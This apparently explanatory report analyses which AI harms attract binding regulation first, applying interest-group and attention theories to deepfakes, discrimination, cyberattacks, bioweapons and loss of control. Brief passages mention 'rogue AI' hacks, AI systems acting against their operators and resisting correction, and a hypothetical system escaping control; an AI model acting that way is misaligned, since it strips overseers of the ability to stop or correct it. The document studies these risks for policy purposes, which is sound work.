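# Which AI risks attract binding regulation first, and what that implies for catastrophic risk

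## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI regulation is the body of law that governs how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is recent, and it deals with harms that have little in common. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects including faked pictures, biased decision software and rogue AI systems. Lawmakers addressed some of these harms years before others and did not start with the largest.

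Lawmakers regulated sexual deepfakes early. These are AI-made sexual images of real people who never agreed to them, and nearly every US state prohibits them. The federal Take It Down Act also gives online platforms 48 hours to act on a victim's removal request. If a platform does nothing, victims can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which explains the process in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Children's use of chatbots has drawn similar attention. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes states passing safeguards while Congress had yet to act.

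Catastrophic risk, meaning a small chance of very large harm such as mass death or damage in the billions of dollars, is covered by fewer laws, and those laws require less. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, covers the laws in California, New York and Illinois on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These laws centre on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. California's law did not cover the OpenAI hack of 2026, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for a San Francisco news site.

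The order in which AI risks are regulated matters a great deal for the rarest and largest harms. Legislators can learn from a bad deepfake case and write a better law the next year. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that prevention is worth more when nobody can reverse the harm, and a pandemic is among the least reversible harms. If binding rules usually arrive after the damage, delay is worst for a hazard whose first instance could kill a million people.

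Campaigners also disagree about whether early laws help later ones. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who expects disaster within years, told TIME that he wanted to outlaw deepfakes first, because nearly everyone agrees that they are bad. He thought politicians who managed that might then be able to deal with artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. An essay in Lawfare similarly argues that concern about present harms and concern about future ones mostly strengthen each other. But a legislature could just as well pass the popular law and consider AI dealt with. Which of these happens depends on why the early rules came early.

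### What counts as a binding rule

Binding regulation means a statute, regulation or official order that a company must obey or face a penalty or a court order. Pledges, accords, technical standards and guidelines don't count. This definition excludes voluntary company plans for managing the risks of stronger models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated such plans in 2025, and describes most of these efforts as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn parts of them into law. The definition also excludes the framework that the White House released in June 2026 for government access to models before release. Companies may decline to take part, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

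Binding rules vary in how much they demand of a company. From the lightest burden to the heaviest, there are five grades:

- A duty to disclose obliges a company to publish information or hand it to officials, and otherwise leaves its behaviour alone. California's frontier law, SB 53, works mainly this way: developers must publish their safety plans.
- A duty to report incidents obliges a company to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours.
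- A duty of conduct obliges a company to do something, or to refrain from it, in the ordinary course of business. Removing an intimate image within 48 hours is an example.
- Prior approval keeps a product off the market until an official agrees to its release, as happens with new medicines.
- A prohibition rules out the product or the act altogether, as most state laws on sexual deepfakes do.

The boundaries between these types of regulation are not always clear. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that comes close to requiring prior approval. Officials with a power to block must act to keep a model off the market, whereas under prior approval it stays off until they approve it. A disclosure duty can also constrain a company's conduct if the state may fine the company for breaking the safety plan it wrote.

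The grades also measure the burden on companies rather than the protection the public gets. A ban on sexual deepfakes places almost no burden on most firms, since few reputable ones wanted to sell them. A duty to test every new model for dangerous abilities could take a developer months. There is also a serious case for light regulation. The AEI study calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A low grade is therefore weak evidence of neglect unless other evidence supports it, such as a stricter draft that failed because the companies it covered fought it.

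### Enacted, in force, enforced

"First" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to when a legislature enacts a rule, when the rule takes effect, or when an authority first enforces it. Among three American laws, a different one comes first by each of these measures.

Colorado enacted a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which addresses sexual deepfakes, in 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, that September. By date of enactment, discrimination came first of the three.

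But Colorado's law never took effect. Its start date slipped from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler. On 27 April a federal court blocked enforcement while a lawsuit went ahead (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). SB 53, the catastrophic-risk law, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026), a full year before Colorado's weakened law can.

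Judged by enforcement, sexual deepfakes come first. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites under the Take It Down Act in May 2026, according to a digest by Newsroom America. Action against frontier developers came later and is less clearly enforcement. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, announced a demand for evidence from OpenAI at the end of September. A subpoena may not lead to a case, though a warning letter is also a mild step.

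Enactment is the natural starting date for a question about politics because it marks when a majority agreed. The date when companies must comply also matters, because it can come much later. Two years after Colorado's legislature agreed to a duty of conduct, companies still did not have to comply with it.

### Nine harms to compare

Nine harms come up repeatedly in arguments over AI law, ranging from common and personal to rare and enormous.

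- Sexual deepfakes humiliate identifiable people, and offenders also use them for blackmail.
- Harm to children from chatbots includes sexual conversations with minors and, as several lawsuits allege, encouragement of self-harm and suicide.
- Election deepfakes are fabricated pictures, recordings or videos that mislead voters about a candidate.
- Algorithmic discrimination occurs when software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a prison sentence treats some groups unfairly.
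- Use of copyrighted work means that AI developers train their models on books, articles, music or pictures without the owners' permission.
- Job loss follows if employers use AI for tasks that they used to pay people to do.
- AI-enabled cyberattack means that intruders use AI to find weaknesses in software, write malicious code or run much of a break-in automatically.
- AI-assisted biological weapons are pathogens or toxins that someone manages to make or spread with an AI model's help.
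- Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can reliably stop or correct them.

Unlike the other harms in the list, copyright harm comes from making AI systems rather than using them, so Curl and Rozenshtein leave it out of their own catalogue. It is still useful here because many of its victims are publishers and studios that can afford lawyers, which most victims of the other harms cannot do.

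The AI risks that could be catastrophic are cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, although most cyberattacks are far too small to qualify. According to CSIS, American frontier AI bills set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the European Union's broader definition includes disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm.

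### Two hypotheses about catastrophic risk

Understanding the main question requires three more terms. A diffuse harm falls on so many people that each has little reason to organise against it. If a phone company overcharges ten million customers by a dollar a month, it takes $120 million a year, but each customer loses only $12, and hardly anyone will spend a day fighting to get that back.

A concentrated interest, by contrast, is a small group whose members each gain or lose enough from a rule to lobby over it. When a town council proposes to double the number of taxi licences, for example, the taxi owners come to the meeting while the passengers stay at home. Concentrated interests are already lobbying over AI law. In October 2026, business groups from technology, banking and other industries pressed Colorado's attorney general to revisit his draft AI rules, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules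 Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported.

A market-stability threat is a danger that could spread through banks, payments or markets and halt them. For example, customers who hear a rumour about one bank withdraw their savings, customers of the next bank see the queue and do the same, and soon even sound banks run short of cash. Financial regulators call this systemic risk. The phrase causes confusion in AI policy because Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of widespread AI use on society, while the EU AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

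Catastrophic AI risk resembles both a diffuse harm and a threat to market stability. Everyone bears the risk, but each person's share of a small probability is tiny, so few people will protest about it. Yet the damage could also come suddenly, spread fast and affect ministers and bankers as well as everyone else, and governments do not usually rely on voluntary measures to prevent that kind of danger. Noam Kolt offers material for both comparisons in a law review article that treats the EU AI Act as still a proposal. He argues that AI companies do not bear the cost of diffuse societal harms and that lawmakers, like other people, systematically overlook rare extreme events. He also compares AI risk to the 2008 financial crisis and draws on financial regulation for ideas about how to prepare.

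According to the diffuse-harm hypothesis, governments neglect catastrophic AI risk for the same reasons they neglect other thinly spread harms. If so, binding rules should mostly come after a disaster. Any that pass sooner should fall in the low grades and have wording that developers accept, while stricter drafts should fail when industry objects. If a government imposed a costly rule before any catastrophe, despite companies' protests, that would count against the hypothesis.

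If the market-stability hypothesis is right, governments would treat the same risk as they would a threatened bank collapse. Officials would act before legislatures do, using standing authority, which is power they already hold by law. They would respond within days or weeks to a near miss, an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not, and would deal directly with a handful of large companies, regardless of public opinion. If officials answered each of several serious warnings with a voluntary arrangement, that would count strongly against the hypothesis.

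The record so far partly supports both hypotheses. CSIS finds that the most burdensome state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law, which fits the diffuse-harm view. But CSIS also records that in June 2026 the federal government barred non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models through an export control directive, which fits the other view. Each hypothesis could hold for a different branch of government or a different hazard. For example, an AI-enabled attack on a payment system would threaten market stability, which central banks are responsible for protecting, but no comparable agency is responsible for preventing loss of control.

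Another explanation, which opponents of catastrophic-risk law can fairly raise, is that lawmakers follow the evidence. Sexual deepfakes have victims who can testify. Bengio and colleagues concede that the case for some of the risks they study, particularly those that depend on future capabilities, rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The evidence has since grown, and by August 2026 several developers reported that their tests could no longer rule out a high level of biological misuse risk, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Still, a legislature that cannot measure a risk has a decent reason to begin by requiring disclosure.

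Evidence alone cannot explain which AI risks are regulated first. Who pays for a rule also seems to matter. Policymakers have known about algorithmic discrimination for nearly a decade, and Colorado still withdrew its duty to prevent it.

### The evidence and its weak points

Five kinds of evidence can help us choose between the hypotheses. Political theory gives reasons to expect some risks to be regulated before others, but a flexible enough theory will fit any outcome after the fact. Historical cases show the whole course from warning to law, but there are few of them, and historians write more about hazards that governments eventually regulated.

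The record of AI law is the most direct evidence, but it is short and still changing. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026), for example, describes a new proposal for AI "speed limits" from around the start of December. Government action on frontier models during 2026 shows how officials responded to powerful systems as they appeared, though one year under one US administration is weak evidence for a general rule.

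Counts and surveys measure attention and opinion, which are poor proxies for legal duties. For example, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 federal documents, a set that mixes proposals with enacted law and omits the general statutes that apply to AI without mentioning it.

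## Theory of interest groups: who gains, who pays and which rules pass

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group of sensible, self-interested people will usually fail to pursue a goal they all want, while a small group will often succeed. Political scientists had previously assumed that people with a shared interest would band together and press for it. If Olson is right, legislatures will hear much more from some victims of AI than from others, whatever the size of the harm.

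### Why large groups stay silent

Olson's argument starts with benefits that nobody can withhold from people who did not pay for them. A campaign that cleans up a city's air benefits every resident, including those who did not donate. Laws that favor a group work the same way. A tariff on imported wheat raises the price that all domestic wheat farmers receive, whether or not they paid dues to the farm lobby.

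Each member of the group therefore gains from success whether or not they help. In a large group, one member's contribution makes almost no difference to the result, so the typical member keeps the money. Everyone else reasons the same way, and the campaign never starts. Olson stresses that this collective action problem arises even when the whole group agrees on the goal and how to reach it. He cites taxation as evidence, since no major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions, despite the strength of patriotism.

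Olson's own formula covers a benefit that one member could buy outright. That member will pay for it alone if his or her share of the group's gain exceeds the total cost. Political campaigns can fail, so for lobbying it is more useful to write the condition with a probability in it. A person contributes if

Δp × L > c

where Δp is the change that the contribution makes to the chance of success, L is the loss that success would spare that person, and c is the cost of contributing.

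In an invented example, a harmful product will cost 300 million people $30 each, or $9 billion in all. A proposed rule would prevent the harm but cost five firms $1 billion each, or $5 billion in all. The country would be $4 billion better off with the rule.

Suppose the rule is worth $30 to a citizen, and that writing to a legislator takes an hour of her time, which she values at $20. If her letter raises the rule's chances by one in a million, it is worth only three thousandths of a cent to her. Suppose also that one of the firms can spend $10 million on a campaign that cuts the rule's chances by five percentage points. The firm expects this to save it $50 million, so it will pay for the campaign even if the other four do nothing. If every citizen gave a dollar, they would have $300 million and could easily outspend the firms. But few people will give one, because no single dollar changes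 the outcome.

The diffuse-harm hypothesis about catastrophic risk relies on the same arithmetic, since a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $3 million is also an expected loss of $30.

The calculation changes for a person who cares about everyone's losses as much as her own. One millionth of $9 billion is $9,000, far more than the letter costs her. In a footnote about utopian movements, Olson similarly noted that even a tiny increase in the probability of an immense benefit could justify one person's effort. People who think AI may kill everyone are in much the same position, which may be why some of them campaign full time. But Olson doubted that this was the best explanation for utopian movements, and he thought people mostly ignore effects below a certain threshold.

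Olson's main test is whether anyone would notice one member's absence. He calls a group "latent" if nobody would, and "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to pay the full cost alone, as each of the five firms does. A latent group can still organise if it offers a selective incentive, meaning a reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual contributes. For example, American farm organisations sold cheap insurance to their members, and many unions made membership a condition of the job. Once organised, a group can take up a new cause with little extra effort. A children's charity, for instance, can campaign about chatbots without first having to find members.

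### Wilson's four cases

Olson's theory mostly concerns who will organise. The political scientist James Q. Wilson asked how the politics of a rule depends on both who gains from it and who pays. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of his book *The Politics of Regulation*, sets out Wilson's four cases. Most of the examples below come from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching text from The Political Analyst's Toolkit.

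| | A few pay | Many pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A few gain** | Interest-group politics: workplace safety law | Client politics: airline regulation from 1938 |
| **Many gain** | Entrepreneurial politics: the 1986 tax reform | Majoritarian politics: the Sherman Antitrust Act |

Supporters of a rule have the easiest time in client politics, because the people who pay for it barely notice. Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938 to regulate airlines, and for decades the board kept out new competitors and approved fares that suited the airlines. In interest-group politics both sides fight, as when unions wanted safer workplaces and employers did not want to pay for them. Majoritarian politics has no strong lobby on either side, and Wilson put the Sherman Act, America's first federal antitrust law, in this category.

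Supporters of a rule have the hardest time in entrepreneurial politics, where the rule benefits many people slightly and burdens a few heavily. It passes only if someone mobilises the many. According to the Toolkit, such programmes usually aren't enacted. The 1986 tax reform passed because its sponsors closed dozens of loopholes at once while also cutting tax rates, which gave wealthy taxpayers a reason to support it.

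Wilson's table has two weaknesses that matter for AI. The legal scholar Peter Schuck, cited by DeLong, asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall, which is often the case and is true of much AI policy. The Toolkit also points out that the distribution of costs is itself a political choice. If a government used taxes to pay for safety tests on AI models, for example, the same protection would move from entrepreneurial towards majoritarian politics. The Toolkit instead sorts issues by which side is organised.

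### Regulation that firms want

Firms sometimes favor regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and benefit from it. He asked why they don't simply demand cash, and answered that a subsidy attracts newcomers, who take a share of it. An industry does better if the government keeps rivals out, holds back substitute products or fixes prices.

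Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railways. The limits were looser in states with many farm trucks, good roads and long rail journeys, on which trucks threatened the railways less. Together these factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. These findings are good evidence that lobbies shape the details of rules, but weaker evidence that they shape everything, because states with poor roads also had an honest reason to keep heavy trucks off them.

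Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, kept Stigler's framework but dropped the idea that one group takes all the gains. In Sam Peltzman's basic model, a politician chooses the rule that brings the largest net support, M:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Some voters gain from a rule, and others pay for it. A more generous rule makes the gainers more likely to support the politician, but it also makes the payers more likely to oppose the politician. The politician stops where a little more generosity would lose as much support as it won. Even the best-connected industry therefore gets less than it wants, and its opponents usually get something.

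Peltzman wrote about prices and profits, but his reasoning should also apply to how strict an AI rule is. A legislator who wants credit for acting on a risk, but also wants to avoid strong opposition from developers, has good reason to choose a disclosure duty over prior approval. So where campaigners and companies are both active, we should expect weak rules, even if the legislator takes the risk seriously.

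The economist Bruce Yandle added moral campaigners to the theory. His example was the laws that stopped shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for religious reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they closed the legal competition for a day. The Baptists supplied a respectable argument for laws that sent customers to the bootleggers, and the two groups didn't need to meet for this to happen.

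### Who might capture a frontier regulator

R Street, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere. It worries that expensive rules would hurt small developers most, and that large developers have a motive to want this because competition is fierce. R Street reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI models have fallen about 80 percent since 2023, and that the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind. But a motive does not show that the companies acted on it, and R Street does not name an AI rule that they obtained this way.

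Dean Ball, a policy analyst, observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. He is more concerned about teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, whose incomes AI could threaten. A central regulator of frontier models would give all of them one place to press for limits, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check an AI system's work. Wilson made a similar argument in 1980, reasoning that if airlines will try to capture their regulator, teachers will try to capture the Department of Education (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2013).

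*The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes how this might happen. It uses a hypothetical agency modeled on the one proposed in SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed in 2024. In this scenario, the feared disasters never arrive and the agency's staff have little to do. Meanwhile, parents start to educate their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions ask legislators for help. The agency understands the models and needs to protect its budget, so it re-examines a developer's safety paperwork, finds a reason to sue, and gets more staff and wider powers the following year.

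This could happen, but an agency whose statute covers only mass-casualty risks would have to persuade a judge that an AI maths tutor posed such a risk. The unions could also lobby the legislature directly, and Ball agrees that such fights will happen under any system of AI governance. One reader replied to the newsletter that without such an agency, politicians would respond to the first big scandal with broader and worse rules. The capture argument seems stronger against a regulator with vague powers over all AI models than against a statute that sets out a few specific duties.

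Companies can also play governments off against each other. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe a trade-off between arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between countries' rules, and fragmentation, in which they must follow different rules in each market. They think countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules, but that conflicting interests will make this harder. A developer can probably move model training abroad more easily than it can move its customers. A threat to leave should therefore work better against rules on how companies build models than against rules on how chatbots talk to children.

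Governments also have a collective action problem. Olson noted in a 1971 appendix to his book that a government will undersupply a benefit if much of it goes to people outside its borders. If one country's rule prevents an AI-assisted pandemic, the whole world is protected, but that country's own companies bear the cost.

### A predicted order for the nine harms

Together, these theories imply that costly rules should pass early where an organised group wants them and late where an organised group would have to pay a lot. The order below covers only duties of conduct and stricter rules, because disclosure duties cost so little that one could pass early for almost any harm.

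| Predicted place | Harm | Wilson's case | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Election deepfakes | Client | Fair |
| 2 | Sexual deepfakes | Majoritarian | High |
| 3 | Harm to children from chatbots | Entrepreneurial | Fair |
| 4 | Algorithmic discrimination | Interest-group | Fair |
| 5 | Use of copyrighted work | Interest-group | Low |
| 6 | AI-enabled cyberattack | Interest-group | Low |
| 7 | AI-assisted biological weapons | Entrepreneurial | Fair |
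| 8 | Job loss | Entrepreneurial, for most workers | Low |
| 9 | Loss of control | Entrepreneurial | Fair |

Election deepfakes are regulated first because candidates have the most to gain from a ban, and elected legislators are candidates themselves. The people it would restrict are scattered pranksters and satirists. Some politicians may want to use the fakes, which is a reason to doubt this explanation. Interest-group theories also leave out the courts, which may strike down limits on political speech.

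Victims of sexual deepfakes have a great deal at stake, but future victims can't form a lobby because they don't yet know they will be victims. The Toolkit makes the same point about future victims of gun violence. An early rule is likely because it faces little respectable opposition. Few people will testify in defense of an app that makes fake nude images of strangers. But online platforms would have to pay to remove the images, and would probably resist if the duty became expensive.

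Parents are a huge latent group and chatbot companies are few, so rules to protect children would normally take a long time to pass. But children's charities and parents' associations already exist, and a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can probably afford to lose its youngest users. A company that makes AI companions for teenagers would fight such rules much harder.

Algorithmic discrimination sets civil rights groups against employers, lenders, insurers and software sellers. Both sides can afford lobbyists, so they are likely to negotiate for a long time and end up with a weaker rule than the first draft. The businesses have an advantage because a rule about hiring software affects every industry, and each industry has its own trade association.

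Copyright is harder to classify. Film studios, record labels and large publishers are few and rich, and so are the leading AI developers, which suggests a fight that neither side can win outright. But copyright owners can already sue developers or sell them licences, so they may get what they want without a new statute. A late law would therefore not prove that their lobby was weak. Freelance illustrators are worse off, since each may lose too little to justify a lawsuit.

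Cyberattacks threaten banks, hospitals and power companies, which are organised and could lose enormous sums. One large bank might gain enough from a rule to lobby for it even if no one else did. But the bank could instead spend the money on its own defences, or ask developers for early access to their best models, and neither would protect anyone else.

Nearly everyone would benefit from rules against AI-assisted biological weapons, but hardly anyone has a special stake in them. Developers would pay for these rules, and companies that sell synthetic DNA might too. The rules should still come sooner than rules on loss of control over AI, because blocking help with pathogens affects only a small part of what a developer sells.

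Job loss covers several cases. If doctors or lawyers persuade a state to require human approval of AI work, that is client politics, because their customers pay slightly higher fees and hardly notice. Such rules could arrive very early. Workers with strong unions face an ordinary interest-group fight. Most office workers have neither a licence nor a union, and Olson listed white-collar workers among the groups with no organisation to look after their interests. In the dictionary entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) says the same of the unemployed and adds that doctors and lawyers usually organise before unions do. Broad protection against job loss, which employers in every industry would oppose, ranks eighth. But a worker may lose a whole salary rather than $30, and workers vote, so this harm could move up the list quickly if many people lost their jobs at once.

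Loss of control comes last because rules against it could delay or forbid a developer's most valuable products. The Toolkit treats defence against asteroids as majoritarian politics, since no group is well organised to support it and none really opposes it. The potential victims of loss of control are just as scattered, but AI developers have shareholders with a reason to oppose the rules. Schuck's objection is strongest here, because nobody knows how the costs and benefits would fall, and developers' staff and investors would be among the victims of a disaster, which might soften their opposition.

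Anyone drawing up a list like this in late 2026 already knows many of the laws that have passed, so the prediction's failures will be more informative than its successes.

### The laws of around 1970

These theories famously fail to explain why Congress passed strict laws on air pollution, water pollution and dangerous consumer products around 1970, even though powerful companies had to pay for them. The political scientist Melnick describes people who want clean air as a classic example of a large, disorganised population in which each person gains only a little. The costs of environmental rules fall heavily on a relatively small number of companies, so by Olson's reasoning the companies should have won.

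Wilson's explanation was the entrepreneur, someone who takes up the cause of people who have not organised. Ralph Nader, a lawyer, did this for car safety in the 1960s. Edmund Muskie led the Senate's work on clean air while preparing to run for president. The usual reasons for not acting do not apply to a politician like Muskie, who could greatly affect a bill's chances and whose career stood to gain. In a later example from the Toolkit, Representative Henry Waxman helped people with rare diseases to organise, and Congress then passed a law to encourage drugs for those diseases.

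In the 1971 appendix, Olson agreed that politicians who want votes may propose laws for people without a lobby, but maintained that it matters a good deal whether a group is organised. Wilson went further and argued that ideas have an independent influence. DeLong quotes his view that an agency's choices depend partly on what its executives "learned in college a decade or two earlier".

Wilson sent students to study government agencies because he thought capture theory was misguided, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. The resulting book covers nine regulatory programmes, and Wilson admitted that he had no particular plan for choosing them. Nine programmes chosen this way are enough to show that industry does not always win, but they cannot show how often an entrepreneur beats an organised industry, which is what a campaigner for catastrophic-risk law would most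 like to know.

The order of events also fits poorly with Olson's theory. According to the Toolkit, the number of organised interests in Washington grew hugely in the 1970s, in response to government programmes that had expanded between 1965 and 1972. Much of the organising therefore came after the laws and cannot explain why they passed. The later lobbies may help to explain why environmental law survived once public excitement had faded, and the Toolkit now classes environmental protection as interest-group politics, with strong lobbies on both sides.

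The timing remains unexplained, since Los Angeles already had choking smog in the 1940s and there were already ambitious senators. Wilson's table helps identify who will resist a rule, but it cannot be used to predict when enough voters will care for a politician to challenge the companies.

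## Theory of attention: why disasters bring rules and rare risks are neglected

A legislature can debate only a few problems at a time, so it leaves most known harms for later. Political scientists who study attention try to explain what makes legislators take one up. Companies can block a rule for decades and then lose within months of a disaster, and this research helps explain that timing, which the influence of interest groups does not.

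### Policy windows and focusing events

John Kingdon based the standard account on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that run mostly independently. The problem stream contains the conditions officials currently think they should fix, the policy stream contains proposals specialists have already worked out, and the politics stream includes elections, public mood and changes of personnel. A law can pass when all three meet in a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often fleeting.

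Suppose a town has a junction where cars often nearly collide. Its engineers planned a roundabout years ago, but no mayor wanted to pay for it. Then a crash kills a teenager just after a new mayor has won on a promise of safer streets, and the town builds the roundabout. If the engineers had started designing it only after the crash, the council might have moved on to school closures by the time they finished. Campaigners therefore have a reason to draft laws that cannot pass yet. In the short period when a law can pass, people with a draft ready also have an advantage, whether or not the draft is good.

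The crash in this example is a focusing event. Mowl (2005), in *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting*, summarises the usual definition of such an event as one that is sudden and rare, does harm or reveals a future harm, affects one place or community, and becomes known to the public and officials at the same time. A deepfake scandal at a school meets all of these conditions, while gradual job loss meets almost none. If a developer finds during private testing that its model can help to make a pathogen, it knows before officials and the public do and has time to prepare its account. A duty to report incidents means officials learn sooner, but the public still learns nothing unless someone publishes the report.

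The political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law, while the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results. Birkland attributes the difference to the visibility of the damage and to how polarised the politics already were. An AI system that briefly escaped its operators' control might cause even less visible damage than Three Mile Island did.

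Disasters are neither necessary nor sufficient for regulation. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues point out in *Recalibrating risk* (2017) that mass shootings in the United States have arguably produced no significant regulatory change, and that Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 without a preceding crisis. They mostly studied crises that led to new rules, so their cases cannot show how often crises do so.

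In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policies tend to stay almost unchanged for years and then change a great deal in a short time, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. In the stable years, a small group of officials, specialists and companies runs the policy, and outsiders leave it alone because the subject seems technical. The group loses control when critics persuade people to see the subject differently, often by taking it to another committee, court or level of government. This happened to American nuclear power, which people first saw as cheap progress and later as a danger.

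A few years of light AI rules are therefore poor evidence that the rules will stay light. But punctuated equilibrium is not much use for forecasting, because a quiet period can also continue.

### How people judge a danger

The psychologist Paul Slovic asked people to rate dozens of hazards and found that two qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, explained many of their answers. People dread a hazard most when it seems uncontrollable, involuntary and able to kill many people at once, and they find it most unfamiliar when it is new and its effects are delayed or hard to see. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

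Judged this way, loss of control should alarm people more than almost any other AI harm. Yet in a University of Zurich study of over 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, most worried far more about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss (SciTechDaily, *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds*, 2025). One likely reason is that people can dread an event and still think it improbable.

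People often judge probability by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. When they asked whether the letter R appears more often as the first or third letter of English words, most people chose the first. R is more common as the third letter, but words that start with R are easier to recall. The same shortcut may lead people to underestimate the risk of an AI system taking over a country, because most can recall a fake picture or a biased decision but none can recall a takeover.

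*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein 2007, first published in 1999) explains how a vivid case can grow into national alarm. People who know little about a danger adopt the beliefs of those around them, which makes those beliefs look better supported to the next person. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they want approval. As more people talk about the danger, examples come to mind more easily, and demand for a law grows. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade. They use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for the activists, companies and officials who try to start one.

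Kuran and Sunstein think these campaigns can do good by ending public apathy, but can also produce wasteful laws about minor risks. Their remedies include insulating civil servants more from public pressure and creating a public database of scientific findings on risk. A sceptic could use the same theory against campaigners on catastrophic AI risk, because it allows for local cascades, in which a belief spreads within a core of activists. But a belief that spreads this way can still be true.

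### Why one victim moves legislators more than a statistic

People also respond more to a person they can picture than to statistics. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic tested this in 2007 with volunteers who had just earned five dollars and could give some of it to a hunger charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the appeal of Rokia's story.

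Legislators presumably feel the same pull, and they also have professional reasons to act on it. An identifiable victim can testify, appear on the news and thank the bill's sponsor. Her name can go on the law, as with Megan's Law, under which authorities tell communities when a convicted sex offender moves in. A legislator who votes against such a bill has to explain the vote to people who know her story. If a biosecurity rule prevents a pandemic, the people it saves never find out that it saved them.

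### The tragedy of the uncommons

*The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016), combines several of these ideas to explain why societies neglect the rarest and largest risks. The title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which, for example, each fisherman takes too many fish and the stock collapses. Fishermen can watch their catches shrink and learn to cooperate, but rare catastrophes give people no such chance to learn. Wiener attributes the neglect to unavailability, mass numbing and underdeterrence.

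Unavailability is the availability heuristic in reverse, where people discount a disaster because they cannot recall one like it. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) adds that people rely on emotional memories to assess risk and have none of human extinction. This explanation fits loss of control well, but it fits AI-assisted biological weapons only partly, because nearly everyone remembers COVID-19, and hardly fits cyberattacks, which are constantly in the news. If unavailability matters most, rules on cyberattacks should come first of these three and rules on loss of control last. Interest-group politics predicts the same order, so the order alone cannot show which explanation is right.

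Mass numbing means that compassion fades as the number of victims grows. *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* (Wiener and Hamilton, 2025) gives an example from 1969, when NASA planned to quarantine the Apollo 11 crew in case they carried dangerous microbes from the Moon. The recovery team opened the capsule at sea, letting the air inside escape, because the water was rough and the cabin was heating up. Wiener and Hamilton think the team put the welfare of three celebrated men ahead of protecting everyone else from a small chance of catastrophe.

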